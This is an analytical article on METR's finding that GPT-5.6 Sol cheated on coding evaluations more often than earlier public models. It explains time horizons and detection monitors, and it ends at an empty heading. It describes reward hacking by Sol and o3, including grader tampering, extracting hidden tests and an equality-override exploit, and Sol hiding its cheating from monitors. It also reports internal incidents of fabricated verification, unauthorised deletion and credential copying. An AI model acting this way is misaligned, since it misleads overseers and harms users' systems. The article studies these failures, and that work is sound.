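# GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate compared with earlier models in METR evaluations

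## How METR tests coding agents and what it counts as cheating

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It measures how much work AI models can do without help, mostly by giving them software and machine-learning tasks and counting how many they finish. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's best-known chart with convincing many people that AI as a whole is advancing exponentially.

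Some models cheat on some tasks by rewriting the code that grades them or by finding the answer key and copying it. In June 2026, METR's summary of its predeployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a higher detected cheating rate than for any other public model METR had run on the same standard setup (METR, 2026). That rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the tasks look like and how METR looks for cheating.

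### The task, the harness and the grader

A model on its own only produces text, so METR runs it inside a harness (also called a "scaffold"), a program that gives the model tools such as a command line, runs its commands on a computer, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The model and harness together make an agent. METR's standard harness is ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, but METR also uses others, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's standing page of results and methods, staff choose the harness on a small practice set of tasks before the main test.

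The agent gets written instructions and usually some starting files, and it works until it submits an answer or uses up its allowance of time or text. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, explains that code running in the task environment computes the score, without a human grader. Automatic grading lets METR run hundreds of attempts in parallel. It also creates an opportunity to cheat, since an agent that can edit files and run commands may be able to access the code that scores it.

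Many coding evaluations use hidden tests, which the model is not meant to see. An agent asked to write a sorting function might get three sample inputs to practise on and then be graded on fifty others, so a program that had only memorised the three samples would fail.

Most of METR's longer tasks come from two sets, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST covers a broad range of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One of its tasks is looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute. Another is writing a script that converts data between two formats, with only examples to show the rules, which takes just under an hour. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies thirtyfold takes eight hours. RE-Bench has seven problems in AI research engineering, each designed to take a human expert about eight hours. In one, the agent must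 minimise the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does. Kwa and colleagues also wrote 66 tasks that take between one and 30 seconds, so that they could measure models as weak as GPT-2.

### The 50% time horizon

METR summarizes each model's results in one number, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model itself works.

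To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt them. On HCAST, it adds bonuses for finishing and for beating the others' times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. METR excludes failed attempts, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate, which Nguyen and Fithian say is the case for 29% of the current tasks.

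Next the agent attempts every task, six times over in METR's current procedure, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Tasks with a sliding score get a pass mark based on human performance. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p_{\text{success}}(\text{agent}, \text{task}) = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}}) \cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

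- $p_{\text{success}}$ is the predicted chance that this agent completes this task.
- $t_{\text{task}}$ is the human time for the task.
- $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which the fit has to find.
- $\beta_{\text{agent}}$ is the steepness of the curve, which the fit also finds.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

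When a task is exactly as long as the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the curve uses logarithms, it depends on ratios of task length, so going from one hour to two moves a task as far along the curve as going from eight to sixteen.

Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A ratio of five corresponds to a slope $\beta$ of about 0.6 with base-2 logarithms. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, that slope predicts success on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks. These are averages over tasks, and an agent's results on a single task are often more consistent. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes,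 succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third.

The shape of the curve is debatable. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Cheating can change the estimate far more than either of these issues because METR has so few long tasks.

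METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Time Horizon 1.1, a suite it released in January (METR, 2026). The suite has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already calls the suite nearly saturated.

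A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so its horizon depends on those 31 long ones, which at six runs each make 186 runs. Relabeling a few dozen of those runs from failure to success can move the horizon far beyond the length of METR's longest task.

In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. The update came five months after the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, which therefore could not use the new tasks.

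### What counts as cheating

METR defines cheating as improving an evaluation result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In earlier posts, METR called much the same behaviour "reward hacking", a broader term for getting a high score or reward without doing the intended task.

The most direct form of cheating is test tampering, which means changing the tests or the scoring code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to build a system for solving programming-contest problems, replaced the function that checks solutions with one that always reports success. It then submitted a trivial program for every problem and got a perfect score.

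Reading hidden answers can leave the grader as it was. In another task o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip, and the grader compared the output with a correct answer it had already worked out. o3's code searched the running program for that stored answer and returned it. (It also switched off a synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so this run involved tampering as well. Real cases do not always sort neatly.)

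An agent can also use a forbidden strategy without tampering with the grader. In one task from MALT, a collection of labelled agent transcripts (METR, 2025), the agent had to train a model without using any hand-written responses. It wrote its own sample answers, including one about the capital of France, and trained the model on them.

METR has to make judgement calls in borderline cases. One RE-Bench task bans most of a machine-learning library's usual building blocks, and models often use the banned ones anyway. METR left that task out of its 2025 reward-hacking results because it could not tell whether the models were trying to get a higher score or had just forgotten the instruction. Yet it did count runs in which an agent wrote code to read the contest answers when there were no answers to read, because training might have instilled the habit. Both decisions are defensible, but another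 evaluator could easily have decided either case differently. MALT also gives separate labels to hard-coded solutions and to brute-force guessing, which some people would call cheating too.

### From a suspicious run to a rate

METR's methods for finding cheats depend on how a task is scored. On RE-Bench, a successful cheat tends to produce an implausibly good result, so in 2025 METR's staff read the runs with anomalously high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run the model had made on that task and found many more attempts, including many that had failed.

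Unusually high scores can't reveal cheating on HCAST, because scores are capped at 1 and a perfect cheat gets the same score as a perfect solution. METR instead had a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read what the agent had done, point out any suspicious steps and estimate how likely it was that the agent meant to cheat. Both the score filter and the model filter raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the runs they flagged. METR now uses a similar procedure, in which language models, keyword searches and staff all flag runs, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. METR has improved its automated monitors since 2025, but they may still miss some cheating.

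Once reviewers confirm a cheating attempt, METR normally marks the run as a failure. This can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting the run as a success gives the model full credit for work it never did. METR can also discard the run, but there are so few long tasks that some may be left with no data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the three methods gave such different time horizons that METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

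The detected cheating rate is a simpler figure than the horizon:

$$\text{detected cheating rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which METR found cheating}}{\text{all runs in the set}}$$

If METR finds cheating in 12 runs out of 1,200, the rate is 1%. A run with three exploits still counts once. Runs with undetected cheating count as honest, so the true rate under the same definition is probably higher than the detected one.

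A cheating rate depends on which tasks and runs are counted. o3 cheated far more often on RE-Bench tasks, where it could see the entire scoring function, than on HCAST, so its rate on one set is a poor guide to its rate on the other. Some published counts cannot be used to estimate a rate at all. MALT contains 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking among 10,919 transcripts, which is just under 1% of the dataset, but METR warns against reading its label counts as rates because odd scores and other selection effects influenced which runs its reviewers looked at.

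The term "reward hacking" can mislead here too. It comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. In METR's tests, the model gets no reward for its score, as METR points out in a footnote. METR infers from behaviour in the tests that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carries the habit into evaluations that presumably resemble the training tasks.

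METR's human testers, by contrast, had a reason to cheat because they earned more for better results. METR knew of only one case in which a person had cheated the way the models do. But people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing that.

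## What METR reported about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its summary of the Sol evaluation on 26 June 2026. Sol is the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which also includes two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. Few people could use Sol yet, because the US government had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report released the same day.

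### What the record claim covers

METR wrote that Sol's detected cheating rate was "higher than any public model we have evaluated on ...". This comparison covers only detected cheating and only public models that METR has evaluated on that harness.

The comparison covers only the cheating that METR's monitors and reviewers detected. A model can have the highest detected rate because it cheats more often or because its cheating is easier to spot. Both may be true of Sol, since METR describes its undesirable behaviour as fairly overt. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, which makes intent easier to judge, and it doesn't say whether it could do the same for every earlier model.

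METR's comparison covers only public models run on the ReAct harness. It excludes any unreleased models METR has tested and any runs on other harnesses such as Codex, even though OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for outside testers. METR believes that a harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can both affect how often a model cheats, so Sol might have had a different rate, and perhaps a different rank, on Codex.

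METR's post gives no percentage and doesn't name the model that previously had the highest cheating rate, so Sol could have cheated slightly more often than that model or several times as often. The post does allow a rough lower bound, because METR had no data left for several long tasks after discarding the cheating runs, which implies that Sol cheated in every usable run on those tasks. If "several" means at least three, and METR made its usual six attempts at each of the 228 tasks, then Sol cheated in at least 18 of 1,368 runs, or 1.3%. The actual rate could be far higher, because this estimate leaves out tasks on which Sol cheated in only some runs.

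Some press reports dropped the qualifiers. The subtitle of Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the model with every model METR has tested, public or not. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* refers to "publicly tested models", which are not the same as public models. eWeek's July 2026 article on the evaluation keeps "detected", "public" and the mention of ReAct.

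### Two ways of getting at hidden answers

METR briefly describes two of Sol's exploits without naming the tasks. In one task, Sol packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions, the drafts an agent hands in before its final answer, and these revealed information about the hidden tests. The grader presumably has to run each draft to score it. If it does so close to the hidden tests, code in the draft may be able to read information that the agent can't access from its own workspace. In the other task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

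Both exploits obtain answers without altering the tests or the scoring code, so they differ from test tampering, such as when o3 replaced the function that checked its solutions. But METR introduces the two exploits as "some examples", so Sol may have tampered with tests in other runs.

How well a cheated score measures an agent's ability depends on how the agent cheated. If an agent replaces the grader, its score contains no information about its ability. An agent that has seen the hidden tests may still have to write a program that passes them, and that program could be anything from a nearly genuine solution to a list of memorised outputs. METR's standard method counts all of these cases as failures.

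### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways, which differ only in how they count the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

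The lowest figure is about a day and a half of human work. The highest, as Transformer points out, is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the interval for the discard method, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows how the counting rule can do this. Suppose an agent makes ten runs on 16-hour tasks, of which three are honest successes, four are cheats and three are failures. Suppose also that the slope of its success curve is 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is typical of the models METR has measured. Rearranging METR's logistic formula gives the horizon from the success rate at a single task length:

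$$h = t \cdot 2^{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\beta}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, $t$ is the task length (16 hours), $p$ is the share of runs that count as successes, and $\beta$ is the slope (0.6).

- If cheats count as failures, the agent has 3 successes in 10 runs. The exponent is about −1.4, and the horizon is about 6 hours.
- If METR discards the cheats, the agent has 3 successes in 6 runs. That is exactly half, so the horizon is 16 hours.
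- If cheats count as successes, the agent has 7 successes in 10 runs. The exponent is about +1.4, and the horizon is about 43 hours.

The agent did the same things in all three cases, but its highest horizon is seven times its lowest. Sol's highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest. If the slope is still 0.6, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to 43% success on 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours corresponds to 92%. For relabelling runs to account for that whole difference, Sol would have to have cheated in about half of its runs on tasks of that length. This estimate is rough, because METR refits the slope each time and a flatter curve would require fewer relabelled runs. But it suggests that Sol cheated in a large share of its runs on the longest tasks, whatever its overall cheating rate was.

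The estimates above 16 hours also rest on very little data. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, which would be 30 runs at six attempts each. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the longest tasks. Discarding runs leaves even less data. The upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end under METR's standard method, and nearly 900 times the lower end under the discard method.

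Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated amounts to assuming that it would have done as well in them without cheating as it did in the others. If Sol mostly cheated when it was stuck, that assumption is too generous and the 71-hour figure is too high.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust, but the standard figure of 11.3 hours is probably the best choice for anyone who has to quote one, because METR treats cheating by other models in the same way. OpenAI follows a similar rule in one of its tests, PostTrainBench Lite, which gives an agent five hours to improve a small language model. A judge model checks for forbidden strategies, such as training on the test data, and gives any run that cheated a score of zero.

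### METR's judgement of Sol's capabilities

Without a usable time horizon, METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR does not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that it reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates Sol below "High", the next level down.

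The trend is weak evidence about any one model, since a model can jump ahead of it, but it can make the highest estimate, 270 hours, look implausible. The Decoder gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, and 270 hours would be about four doublings beyond that. OpenAI's own tests also suggest a more ordinary improvement. On 41 real bugs from OpenAI's internal research experiments, Sol did meaningfully better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but still failed on many of the difficult ones. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that Sol was not at the Critical level, but described it as rather misaligned even on ordinary coding tasks.

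### The terms of METR's access

OpenAI gave METR API access to Sol, including the raw chain of thought. METR could use both the final model and a "railfree" version. METR doesn't define "railfree", but the term suggests fewer safety restrictions. OpenAI also updated its answers to key claims from a questionnaire that METR had used in a pilot risk report.

In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material and not extend to METR's conclusions about safety. METR reports that the review led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns against treating the evaluation as robust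 formal oversight.

This probably matters little for the finding that Sol cheated a lot. METR did the runs itself, and OpenAI did not block the result even though it is unflattering to the company. METR can also freely publish any part of the evaluation that relies only on information that is now public. OpenAI could have influenced the capability judgement more, because METR based it partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

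### How OpenAI compares Sol with GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the full version of the safety report, followed on 9 July. It summarizes METR's findings, including Sol's "unusually high" detected rate of cheating. The summary leaves out the comparison with other public models and all three time horizons.

OpenAI believes the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training intended to make the model more persistent. Persistence is a plausible explanation, since an agent that won't give up has more chances to find a forbidden route. Better instruction following is a less obvious reason for breaking a task's rules, but it makes more sense given OpenAI's observation that misbehaving models tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Such a model might read the hidden tests while still following every written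 instruction.

The system card also has several comparisons between Sol and GPT-5.5. Some come from two outside groups: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming.

| Behaviour | Setting | Sol compared with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a user would strongly object to | Simulated coding sessions at OpenAI | More often |
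| Misrepresenting completed work | Simulated ChatGPT conversations | About 30% less often |
| Attempted cheating | AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 12% of samples, against 15% |
| Metagaming in the chain of thought | OpenAI's alignment tests | Slightly more often |
| Mentioning that it is in an alignment test | Apollo's tests | 16% of samples, against 43% |

AISI's result is the most direct comparison of cheating here, and in it Sol cheated slightly less than GPT-5.5, by three percentage points. AISI could read Sol's full chain of thought but not GPT-5.5's, which should have made cheating easier to spot in Sol, so the true gap may be larger. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples, and a gap this small could easily be noise. AISI's tasks also differed from METR's. On one task that was impossible to solve honestly, Sol used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an external service, which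 set off a security alert at AISI.

The coding comparison, in which Sol does worse, comes from a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI takes the beginnings of real sessions between its staff and a coding agent, and has both models continue from the same point. Another model simulates the tools' responses, so the agents can't change anything real. A monitor then reads the result and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples of a 3 include disabling monitoring systems and deleting cloud data without asking. The simulation is fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

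Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. OpenAI stresses that the absolute rates are low. Transformer read the longest bar on OpenAI's chart as 0.00251, or about one in 400, and argued that this was not so comforting for coding tasks taken from real work. thezvi read the same bar as covering only one kind of misbehaviour, circumventing restrictions. If so, the rate for all level-3 actions together is at least as high and probably higher. The monitor classifies only the final turn of each simulated session, so "one in 400 tasks" is also a loose description.

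In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented its work less often than GPT-5.5 did. Some of the changes OpenAI found in these simulations may be due to chance, because it used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. Even so, a model can plausibly become more honest in chat and more reckless in long coding sessions, where it has more tools and can keep working for longer.

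OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, instead of only about the task. OpenAI calls Sol's rate of metagaming "slightly higher" than GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. The company found significantly more metagaming on some tests than others, particularly on impossible coding tasks, and very little in deployment simulation.

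Apollo's figures don't necessarily contradict this, because Apollo measured something narrower. A model can reason about how a grader will score its answer without mentioning that it is in an alignment test. Apollo also cautions that the lower figure could mean either that Sol is less aware of being in a test or that its awareness is less visible.

AISI also studied concealment, using a set of machine-learning tasks called ImpossibleMLEBench. The instructions tell the model to aim for impossibly good scores, which gives it an incentive to cheat. Sol called some of its strategies cheating in its reasoning, but often played them down or left them out when it summarised its solution for the user. It also sometimes seemed to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it expected. AISI found that monitors worked well on Sol when they could read its reasoning and much less well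 when they could see only its actions. In OpenAI's own tests with broken tools and impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.5's to reveal that it would present unverified work as finished.

### Test runs and incidents inside OpenAI

Separately from METR's tests, OpenAI reports that it saw Sol cheating on tasks and fabricating research results during internal use. In one case, Sol changed a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When the user challenged it, Sol found that the script had simply assigned the known target value.

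In other internal incidents, unrelated to test scores, Sol went beyond what users had authorised. A user gave it permission to delete three virtual machines, and when Sol couldn't find them, it deleted work on three different ones without asking. On another occasion, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job couldn't read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden caches for login credentials and copied them to another machine without authorisation. OpenAI says system prompts that emphasise persistence can make such behaviour more pronounced.

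These incidents can't have contributed to METR's detected cheating rate, which comes from METR's own runs on its task suite. The Decoder conflates the incidents with the test runs when it writes that during testing Sol exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and "then tried to cover its tracks". METR doesn't describe any cover-up in its test runs. Its one specific example, in which Sol tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, comes from the incidents OpenAI reported. The mistake is understandable, because METR mentions "cheating and concealing misbehavior" together and attributes them jointly to its own observations and OpenAI's incidents. The Decoder also credits OpenAI's internal monitoring with catching the cheating, but METR itself found the cheating in the test runs.

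METR found the two kinds of evidence together somewhat reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI could detect and was willing to report these fairly overt problems, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use extensively and for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less.

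thezvi accepted that the point was valid but was less reassured by it, because Sol's attempts were blatant and therefore easy to catch. He thought it more important that Sol cheated even when it was likely to get caught, and that it was already trying, however clumsily, to avoid detection across instances. This seems the stronger argument. Catching an obvious cheat is evidence that the monitoring works on obvious cheats, and it says much less about how the same monitoring would fare against a careful one.

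## What METR found in earlier models

METR published its first detailed account of cheating in June 2025, a year before it tested Sol. It has since changed both its tasks and its monitors. For some models it reports the percentage of runs with cheating, for others a pair of time horizons, and for others only that they cheated. METR produced most of the earlier figures while measuring capabilities. In its progress report for September to November 2025, it listed tracking unintended model behaviours over time among the work it hoped to begin in 2026.

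### Models before o3

The oldest model in METR's June 2025 post is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in October 2024. METR used that model's RE-Bench runs to compare its two ways of finding cheats, the check for unusually high scores and the monitor built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cheating runs. The monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one.

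That makes five known cheats. The monitor caught two of the three that the score check found. If it catches two-thirds of all cheats, the four it found suggest a total of about six, so both methods missed about one. This estimate assumes that the two methods miss cheats independently, which is doubtful because a subtle cheat with an ordinary score could easily get past both. METR doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't calculate a cheating rate from the five known cheats.

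METR noticed similar behaviour in two later models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It gives no counts for either, so we can't tell whether o1, for example, cheated in one run in a thousand or one in fifty. METR wrote mainly about o3 because it had many examples from that model, which is a sensible way to choose illustrations but doesn't provide a baseline for comparison.

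### o3, April to June 2025

OpenAI gave METR early versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini before their release in April 2025, and METR spent 15 days evaluating them. In its system card for the two models, OpenAI wrote that METR found o3 reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* puts the rate at 1–2%.

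The frequency of cheating varied a lot between tasks. In one RE-Bench task, Optimize a Kernel, the agent has to make an operation on a graphics chip run as fast as possible. METR found that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs, or 21%. In some of those runs, it replaced the timing functions with ones that recorded almost no time.

By June METR had found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which works out to at least 30% of runs there. These figures come from a version of o3 that OpenAI never released, though METR saw similar results with the released version. They exclude the RE-Bench task with the banned library functions.

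The April figure covers all task attempts and June's 0.7% covers only HCAST, so the two don't conflict. Both "1%" and "30%" are accurate cheating rates for o3, depending on which tasks are counted, and a single percentage for a later model may also depend on that choice.

METR suggests three reasons why it found a higher rate of cheating on RE-Bench than on HCAST. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, the tasks may be harder, and METR used a different harness. METR also searched for cheating more thoroughly on RE-Bench, since on HCAST its staff read only the runs flagged by a monitor that METR calls crude. Missed cases can explain only part of the gap, though. For them to explain all of it, the monitor would have had to miss about 98% of the cheating on HCAST, and it missed a much smaller share with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New).

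On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run METR generated. It was probably the task of speeding up a fine-tuning script, which an independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, identifies as the most hackable.

Some of o3's exploits took skill. In one run, the grader compared o3's output with the correct answer using the ordinary equality test, `a == b`. Without doing any of the computation, o3 returned an object of the right shape and type that redefined equality, so the comparison came out true whatever the object contained.

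### Whether o3 knew it was cheating

To test whether o3 cheated because it had misunderstood the task, METR asked it, after it had produced a plan to cheat, whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. When the plan was to fetch the grader's stored answer, o3 answered no in all 10 attempts. For its exploits on some other tasks, it reliably answered yes.

A small pilot with OpenAI gave METR some evidence of what o3 was considering when it acted, which a model's answers afterwards don't show. METR wrote instructions for a classifier, a model that reads a chain of thought and estimates how likely it is to involve reward hacking. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then sent back the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. The flagged chains of thought contained reasoning about reward hacking that closely matched o3's visible output. They were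 terse, often without complete sentences, but METR's staff could follow them.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It added different instructions to the fine-tuning task, which it calls Optimize LLM Foundry, and ran the model 20 times with each. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

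This result is striking but narrow. METR counted plans to cheat in the model's first response and didn't follow each run to its end. Finding 14 in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 48% to 85%. All 20 attempts were on a task where o3 was already unusually prone to cheating, and METR expected the model to see that the scientific setting was contrived. OpenAI's filters sometimes blocked the prompts, and METR reran those. If the filters were reacting to the cheating, the true rate was higher than the measured one.

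METR's only comparison between o3 and older models is in a footnote to the June post. METR writes that it hasn't measured the overall frequency of reward hacking across models, but its impression is that o3 does it "substantially more often than previous ones". That impression deserves some weight because METR's staff had read many transcripts. But they had also just searched o3's runs unusually closely, so they may have noticed more reward hacking there.

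### GPT-5

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It had another model read GPT-5's reasoning, mainly to check for sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The review suggested that GPT-5 wasn't sandbagging, but it also "detected many cases of the model cheating", according to METR's progress report for that summer. The report doesn't give a percentage.

"Many" cases could mean ten or a hundred in a thousand runs, a rate of 1% or 10%. METR also had better access to the model's reasoning than it had with o3, when it had to send a classifier to OpenAI and wait for a selection of results. Finding more cases could therefore reflect more cheating or better access to the reasoning.

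### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The best-documented rate after o3 is for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and reviewers judged 14 of them (3.6% of all 385) to be real reward hacks.

METR had tested the monitor on known cheating by other models, and the monitor caught 95% of it. If it did as well here, it missed about one case. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the known cases include only cheating that somebody managed to find.

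Set beside o3's 0.7% on HCAST, 3.6% looks like a fivefold increase. But the 385 runs include RE-Bench, where o3 cheated far more often. METR used 90 HCAST tasks in this evaluation, and RE-Bench has seven problems. If it spread the runs evenly, about 28 of them were RE-Bench runs. A model that cheated exactly as often as o3, at 0.7% on HCAST and 30% on RE-Bench, would then have produced about 11 cheats:

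$$357 \times 0.007 + 28 \times 0.30 \approx 11$$

METR found 14, and chance could easily account for the difference. This doesn't establish that the two models were alike, because the even split is an assumption and the two evaluations used different monitors. But it does mean that the published numbers don't establish a rise from 0.7% to 3.6%.

Counting the 14 cheats as failures gave a time horizon of about 2 hours 45 minutes, and counting them as successes gave about 3 hours 48 minutes, a noticeable but manageable difference. The upper end of the confidence interval rose more, from 6 hours to 10.

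METR also looked for tasks that the model was failing unfairly, for example because they assumed tools it didn't have, and found seven. Excluding those and counting the cheats as successes raised the time horizon estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR thought even this was far from concerning, so the treatment of cheating didn't affect its conclusions about risk. Seven months later, Sol's estimate varied so much with the treatment of cheating that METR had no time horizon it considered reliable.

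The choice of harness affected the measured time horizon more than the cheats did. METR's own harness for long tasks gave the published result, while OpenAI's Codex harness gave a time horizon of less than an hour in a rougher test. METR doesn't report whether the cheating rate also differed between the two harnesses.

### Later GPT-5 models and Claude

METR moved to its larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It then added GPT-5.2 to its results page on 4 February, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, GPT-5.4 on 10 April and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. Reviewers checked flagged runs for all of these models under the standard procedure, but the page charts time horizons rather than cheating rates. On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so time horizons quoted from February may be out of date.

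Two different time horizons are in circulation for GPT-5.4. According to Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, METR measured 5.7 hours when it counted reward hacks as failures and about 13 hours when it counted them as successes. These figures are plausible but second-hand. The article, published on gentic.news, is labelled as AI-generated and attributes the results to an unnamed observer. It also describes the time horizon as how long a model can operate on its own, which is a common mistake about what METR measures.

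Smith gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 12 hours under the standard rule. That is well above GPT-5.4's horizon if cheating counts as failure, and slightly below it if cheating counts as success. The second comparison isn't quite fair, because it counts GPT-5.4's cheats as successes but uses Opus 4.6's standard score. Opus 4.6 may have cheated too, in which case counting its cheats would raise its horizon above 12 hours.

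METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, it was the first model in the range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR added a warning about measurements above 16 hours to its results page the same day it added the model.

METR's page lists GPT-5.5, Sol's immediate predecessor, among recent models without a time horizon, along with Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. METR's policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in, but it also skips models for lack of staff time, so the missing estimate is not evidence that GPT-5.5 cheated too much to measure. The gap is still unfortunate, because the most direct way to test whether cheating rose with Sol would be to compare its rate with METR's rate for GPT-5.5 on the same tasks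 and harness.

### The Frontier Risk Report

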